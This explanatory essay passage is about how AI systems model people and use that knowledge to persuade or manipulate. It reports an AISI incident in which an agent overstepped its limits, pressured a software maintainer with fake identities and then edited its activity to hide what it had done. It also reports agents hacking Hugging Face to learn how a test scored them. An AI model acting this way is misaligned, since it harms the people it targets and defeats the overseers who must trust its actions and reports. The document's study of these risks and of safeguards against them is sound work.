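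People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, but memory did not strengthen this effect. Memory also did not make them accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions in a task about new uses for a household object. People in the memory group did accept more of its plausible suggestions, and the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster, which would give a chatbot more material for a user model. These last two findings come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of outcomes tested, so they need to be replicated.

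The trial also shows that personalisation can have effects that don't come from personal information. After the first session, people in the memory group were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than those in the group without personalisation. The chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its instructions to personalise replies caused the difference.

Five short sessions may be too few to show what memory does over time. Akbulut and colleagues note that the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the chatbot had access to earlier conversations. Access made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, but had no detectable effect on their social or emotional health. No trial has yet measured both how often a chatbot with memory agrees with people's mistakes and whether those people become more confident in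 them.

### Tailored replies on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The researchers did not tell the members. Members can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, so the researchers could measure persuasion outside the laboratory.

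*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its results, describes replies to 1,061 posts, which the researchers randomly divided into three groups. In the first group, a language model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the reply used these traits. In the second, the AI based its reply only on the post. In the third, a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas wrote the reply.

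Replies that used inferred traits won a delta 18.0% of the time, compared with 16.8% for replies based only on the post. This difference could easily be due to chance. If the groups were about equal in size, its margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points, and reliably detecting a true difference of 1.2 points would take about 16,000 posts in each group. The result is consistent with the laboratory trials, where demographic data added little to persuasion. People who post on this forum also usually explain their reasoning, so the AI may already have had the most useful information about them.

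The model trained on successful comments won deltas only 9.0% of the time. Copying the style of persuasive members therefore doesn't seem to explain the other two groups' higher rates, although those groups also used different underlying models.

All three rates are well above the 2.7% for comments by ordinary members, but this comparison was not randomised. The researchers left out posts that required recent knowledge. Their system wrote 16 drafts of each reply and posted the one that another model ranked highest. The researchers also excluded posts no longer online, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts. If people who found the replies unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the reported rates are too high.

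The experiment's ethical faults were more serious. Members had not agreed to take part or to let an AI system search their histories for personal traits. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some comments were written as if by a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, or someone working at a domestic violence shelter. The team says a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content, which makes the invented identities harder to excuse.

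The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the team later abandoned the study.

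The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. A reader might be persuaded by a comment about sexual violence because she believes a victim wrote it, even if the same argument from anyone else would not persuade her. The team's summary does not report separate results for comments with invented identities, so we can't tell how much of the AI's success came from its arguments. Like the companion apps' emotional appeals, an invented identity can work even when the AI knows nothing about the particular reader.

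### Test agents with live internet access

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive people without being asked to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. It had given the agents live internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so conditions differed from ordinary use.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to make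 it look harmless. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

To plan this, the agent needed at least some information about how the project works, such as who can approve new code. It also acted as if pressure from several people might change a maintainer's decision. This looks like a simple model of the institution combined with a general model of people. But people have used fake supporters to pressure software maintainers before, and Mythos 5 probably learned about such cases in training, so imitation could explain the fake identities. Imitation explains the later edits less well, because they responded to what someone had just noticed, though hiding evidence is also a familiar tactic.

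AISI says the agent acted as it did to complete its task. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone or prohibited it from doing so. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task had no permitted solution. That error can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the information they needed.

AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed. The agent may have mistaken the maintainer for a fictional character, as Gemini may have done with the president, but the risk to the project was the same either way.

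The 10 runs also don't give a reliable estimate of how often such behaviour occurs. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed to have done so mainly to understand how a test scored them. This behaviour requires some interest in how the test works, but it can be simple reward-seeking and need not involve a model of what the testers believe.

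The test suggested for the booking chatbot would also work for the AISI case. In a closed simulation, researchers could tell the agent that an automatic check decides whether to accept the code and that nobody reads the comments. If the agent still invented supporters as often as it does when a maintainer decides, it would probably be repeating a familiar tactic, unless it had recognised the simulation as a test.

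## Proposals to limit what AI systems know about people

The agent in AISI's exercise researched who the software's maintainers were before it pressured one of them. It could not have planned this without a model of people, although it might still have copied the tactic. Some researchers have therefore asked whether advanced AI could do useful work without modelling people at all. Others would let a system keep its knowledge of people but remove its reasons to exploit that knowledge, or would restrict only what it knows about each user.

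### When looking good is evidence of being good

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, imagine an advanced AI system that designs a public transport network for a new city. Its developers test it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting figures and arguments. How much the developers should trust the designs depends on whether the system models people.

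A system that knows what planners approve of, as well as about transport, can systematically make bad designs look good to them, so their approval is no longer an independent check. A system that knows only about transport could do this only by accident.

Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and planners approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If knowledge of the planners helps the system get 60% of its bad designs approved, that probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.3) = 0.6.

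Removing the human model can still leave hidden flaws, because developers who keep adjusting a system until they see no more flaws are also selecting for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker because it operates only when someone inspects the results, not at every step of training.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a programming model misled evaluators without needing to know anything about them, because training had rewarded code that passed simple checks. This suggests that keeping knowledge of people out of a system protects an audit only if the developers don't also train the system on the auditors' approval or something close to it.

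### Close to manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that a system with an accurate model of people is only a small change away from one that manipulates them. A tutor that can work out why a student misunderstands fractions could use much the same knowledge to get her to click "I understand" even if she doesn't.

Garrabrant later said his main worry was not that one kind of system would spontaneously turn into the other. He thinks overseers have a better chance of telling whether a system is thinking about people at all than whether its thoughts about them are honest or manipulative. If so, a ban on all human modelling would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. With current tools, overseers may not be able to do even the easier task in a chatbot, since the most accurate probes for users' traits did no better than a classifier given only the wording.

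*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger known as ARCHES, raises a similar concern about detailed models of human cognition. Such models could help a system understand what people mean, but also help it find weak points in their reasoning.

Programming errors may also do more harm in a system that represents human values. If a bug reverses the goal of a system that knows what people value, the system could pursue what they most want to avoid, whereas a puzzle solver with the same bug would just fail to solve puzzles. In a mild case that OpenAI described in 2019, a bug reversed the reward while the company was training a language model on people's ratings. OpenAI had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else.

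If an AI system cares about people, others can pressure it by threatening those people, even if the system was built correctly. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

### Why people are hard to leave out

Kumar and Garrabrant describe the main difficulties with their own proposal. A system with no knowledge of people may prove theorems very well, but someone still has to turn a human problem into a theorem. Written specifications usually leave out things that people care about. For example, a specification for a transport network might minimise average travel time without including step-free access for passengers with prams.

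AI systems also get information about people from the tasks they are given. Designing a transport network, for example, requires knowing where people live and how far they will walk. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them.

Some useful systems, however, have little or no model of people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that developers should favour tasks such as physics and engineering over sales and marketing. But he doubts that systems without models of people can do enough for this approach to be the main route to safe AI.

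Shah also points out that human oversight teaches a system about people. Supervisors of a physics system need not reveal much about themselves if they check only whether its answers are right. But if they also correct its reasoning, which Shah considers valuable for safety, their corrections show how they think and what they notice. The same corrections would teach a sales system very little more about people, because it has already learned about them from its task.

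Garrabrant accepts that overseeing an AI system closely conflicts with keeping it ignorant of people. He regards the two risks as different in kind and wants research on both. Shah expects ignorance of people to offer less protection as systems become more capable. A highly capable system with its own goals could discover that people control the resources it needs, and could then learn about those people quickly.

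### When knowledge is not the goal

Misalignment can also come from a wrong model of people, and that model may be in the training method. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Dragan, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, describes a user who asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and gives her someone else's table. She sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. The training method treats her approval as evidence that she wanted what the AI did, although she had no idea what it had done.

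The system need not be ignorant of what people want. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a house of cards because it didn't know that anyone cared about the cards. Language models now have this knowledge, but it is difficult to turn it into a training objective. Developers could ask the model what people want, but its answers are not stable enough. In one of her examples, a model rejected giving people a false sense of happiness when it had to explain its answer, but accepted it when it could answer only yes or no.

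Removing a system's knowledge of people would not correct a goal learned from misleading feedback, but it could make the wrong goal easier to notice. Dragan argues that a system has a reason to hide what it is doing if it knows people would object. If it thinks they would approve, it will act openly, and they can stop it.

One of her suggestions is that a system should remain uncertain about what people want. If a little persuasion earned approval in training, for example, the system should not conclude that a lot is better. This would help with gaps in the feedback, but not with feedback that is consistently wrong, as in the restaurant.

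### After training on human text

Kumar and Garrabrant advised developers to decide early whether a system should model people, and to do it either very well or not at all. They expected a system trained in a computer-generated environment to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on people's text and videos. The leading developers have since built their systems on human text. Predicting what someone writes next can require inferring what that person believes, as Andreas's toy encyclopedia shows.

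The proposal therefore comes too late for today's chatbots as a whole, but it still makes sense for specialised scientific systems. The argument about independent audits also still holds, because developers can choose checks that don't depend on human approval. For example, a system can't shorten the queues in a traffic simulation by writing a persuasive summary, although it may exploit flaws in the simulator, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did.

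*AI and World Models* (2026) takes this idea further with an "Engineer AI" that would have to prove its designs safe, with ordinary software checking the proofs. It would still need some shared understanding with its user to work out what she wants built. A proof would also show only that the design meets the stated requirements, so the pram problem would remain.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, proposes separating knowledge from goals instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world, including people, without trying to change it. Bengio and his colleagues hope to use it for research and as a guardrail that checks the actions of AI agents. Such a system should be able to predict deception without deceiving anyone, just as a scientist can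 study how a fraudster plans without planning a fraud.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. The first step is to change the training data. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe, and the data record only that the company said so. The predictor has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the product is safe.

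This is meant to reduce the human simulator problem, because developers could ask whether the diamond is in the vault, not what someone watching the camera would say. But outside science and mathematics, the predictor's training data contains few confirmed answers to such questions. Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor will learn to answer them truthfully because the facts are usually the simplest explanation of what many people say. They acknowledge that this assumption still needs testing and that their design only partly solves the problem.

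The second step is to train the predictor to estimate

P(answer | question, data),

where the data are fixed in advance. Training never rewards an answer for what happens after someone reads it, a property called consequence invariance. The thumbs-up signal that made Williams's chatbot manipulative would break this rule, because it rewards a reply for its effect on the user.

Finally, a separate program uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the log-odds of a harm the developers specified, and withholds the answer if the rise is too large. Because the rule uses log-odds, a rise in probability from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 9%.

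### What the safety proof establishes

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would still raise the risk of the specified harm too far despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping predictors according to how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the predictors are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

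The proof is short, but showing that C and R are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harm, and R to be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors.

Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This number is only their illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Errors often share a cause. A predictor that wrongly treated dependence on a chatbot as impossible might misjudge all 10,000 replies, and that single mistake could be far more likely.

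The theorem also measures danger by the best estimate the training data support. If the data suggest that dependence on chatbots is harmless, a predictor that gives the same estimate will count as safe. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data would contain enough information about the relevant dangers.

They propose testing their claim by training many predictors, comparing those that meet the training objective about equally well, and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that the assumed R is too small. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because the search might have missed them.

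### Predictions that change what they predict

People act on the predictions they read. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 20% if the predictor announces 20%, but with probability 99% if it announces 99%, because customers will then rush to withdraw their money. Either announcement would be accurate once published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that a predictor scored against later events could improve its score by choosing between such answers. It would score better here by announcing 99%, since near-certain events are easier to predict.

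Scientist AI's training would not reward this choice, because the data are fixed before the predictor answers anything. The surrounding program would choose between the two forecasts by explicit rules that people can inspect, for example by picking the less harmful one. That seems better than leaving the choice to an opaque network, but the safety of the whole system would then depend on those rules.

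People can also pursue their own goals with a predictor that has none. A company could ask it how likely a customer is to stay after each of 50 possible messages, then send the one most likely to keep the customer. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly made models more persuasive by using a trained predictor to choose between replies. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their guarantee. The guardrail would stop the company only if the guardrail's operator had listed this kind of manipulation as a harm.

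Other critics doubt the separation itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that a system answering questions in a lasting world is still an agent whose only actions are text, and that economic pressure favours more autonomous systems. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that a guardrail of this kind cannot reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful system.

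Scientist AI remains a proposal. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the training data has to achieve but give no finished method for doing it, and they list experimental tests as future work. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that developers can build AI without hidden goals. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

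### Showing, editing and deleting a user model

Developers could apply more modest limits to existing chatbots. For example, they could show users what the system has inferred about them and let them correct it, as the dashboard for Llama-2-Chat did. Nobody has tested whether such a display protects users from manipulation. The display could also mislead users if its probes respond to the users' wording rather than to what the model has inferred.

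If users could edit every inference a model makes about them, some could use this to get around its safeguards. Llama refused far fewer harmful requests when Holmov and colleagues made its representation of the user's intent more benign. A user with a slider for her own intent could make the same change, and a child could set his age to "adult". Developers could show these inferences without making them editable, though a malicious user might still learn from the display how to appear harmless.

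ChatGPT already has a simpler control, which lets users read and delete the memories it has saved about them. They can't control what the network infers from the current conversation, so if a user deletes a note saying that she is anxious, the network may infer it again from her next message.

Limiting what models remember about users seems more promising for reducing flattery than for reducing persuasion. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made some models much more sycophantic. In political conversations, however, personal data added little to persuasion. Limiting memory also would not remove a model's general knowledge of what persuades people.

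Personal data may matter more when only a few people are vulnerable. Williams's chatbot could target vulnerable users only because it could tell them apart from the others. But the clues were in the prompts, so deleting old conversations would not have removed the clues.

Forgetting also has drawbacks. A chatbot that keeps no record of past conversations can't detect that someone has asked about lethal doses on three different evenings. And if developers shorten the record carelessly, it may keep a user's mistake and lose the correction, as happened with some of the memory systems Bensal and colleagues tested. A sensible compromise would be to keep corrections and safety warnings, delete guesses about personality and politics, and test whether this reduces flattery. Such a test would take much less work than building a new kind of AI.

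### Testing for manipulation before release

Developers can also measure how a system uses its knowledge of people, without limiting that knowledge. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) proposes that companies test a model's ability to manipulate, including its theory of mind, before their own employees start using the model.

A low score on theory of mind should offer little reassurance, however, because o3 persuaded people even though it failed the hidden version of MindGames against a bot. Tests should therefore measure effects on people directly. They should also measure how often a model tries to manipulate without being asked, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* does. Both kinds of test are less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested.

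Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to such assessments. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition covers using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

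Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets a critical level for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The original framework had tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as medium risk in that category in 2024. The company said it would address persuasion by other means, such as prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying. It again committed itself to assessing manipulation when it signed the EU code a few months later.

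The words "substantially" and "distortion" leave much to the tester's judgement. A company's conclusions about a model could also depend on when it measured the effect, since most of the change in opinion in the 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues wore off within months.

### Laws on manipulation and reading emotions

The EU's AI Act mostly restricts how AI systems influence people, not what they know about them. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect.

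The harm requirement leaves gaps. A companion app that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye is manipulative, but a regulator might not consider a few extra messages a significant harm. The Act also bans systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It does not cover gullibility, which distinguished many of the users whom Williams's chatbot harmed.

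The Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. For example, a call centre may not use voice analysis to detect anger in its employees, but this ban does not stop it from detecting anger in its customers.

Software that infers the same employees' emotions from the content of their emails also falls outside the ban. This makes more sense if the ban is meant to prevent unreliable judgements than if it is meant to stop employers from knowing how their staff feel. The evidence that faces reveal feelings is weak, and text can reveal them more directly. Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition from biometric data as high-risk and requires organisations to inform the people they use it on.

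Other rules may require a provider to infer emotions. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, more narrowly requires a procedure for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts.

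A company required to detect users' distress would also have the information it would need to exploit that distress. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by allowing the company to use its estimate of a user's distress only for safety, and not for advertising, pricing or keeping users in a conversation. Inspectors would then need to check how the company uses the estimate, which is harder than checking whether it makes one.

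The Chinese draft also prohibited providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave, and required the service to stop promptly when they ask. An inspector can test this simpler protection by asking to end a conversation, without having to find out what information the app has about its users.
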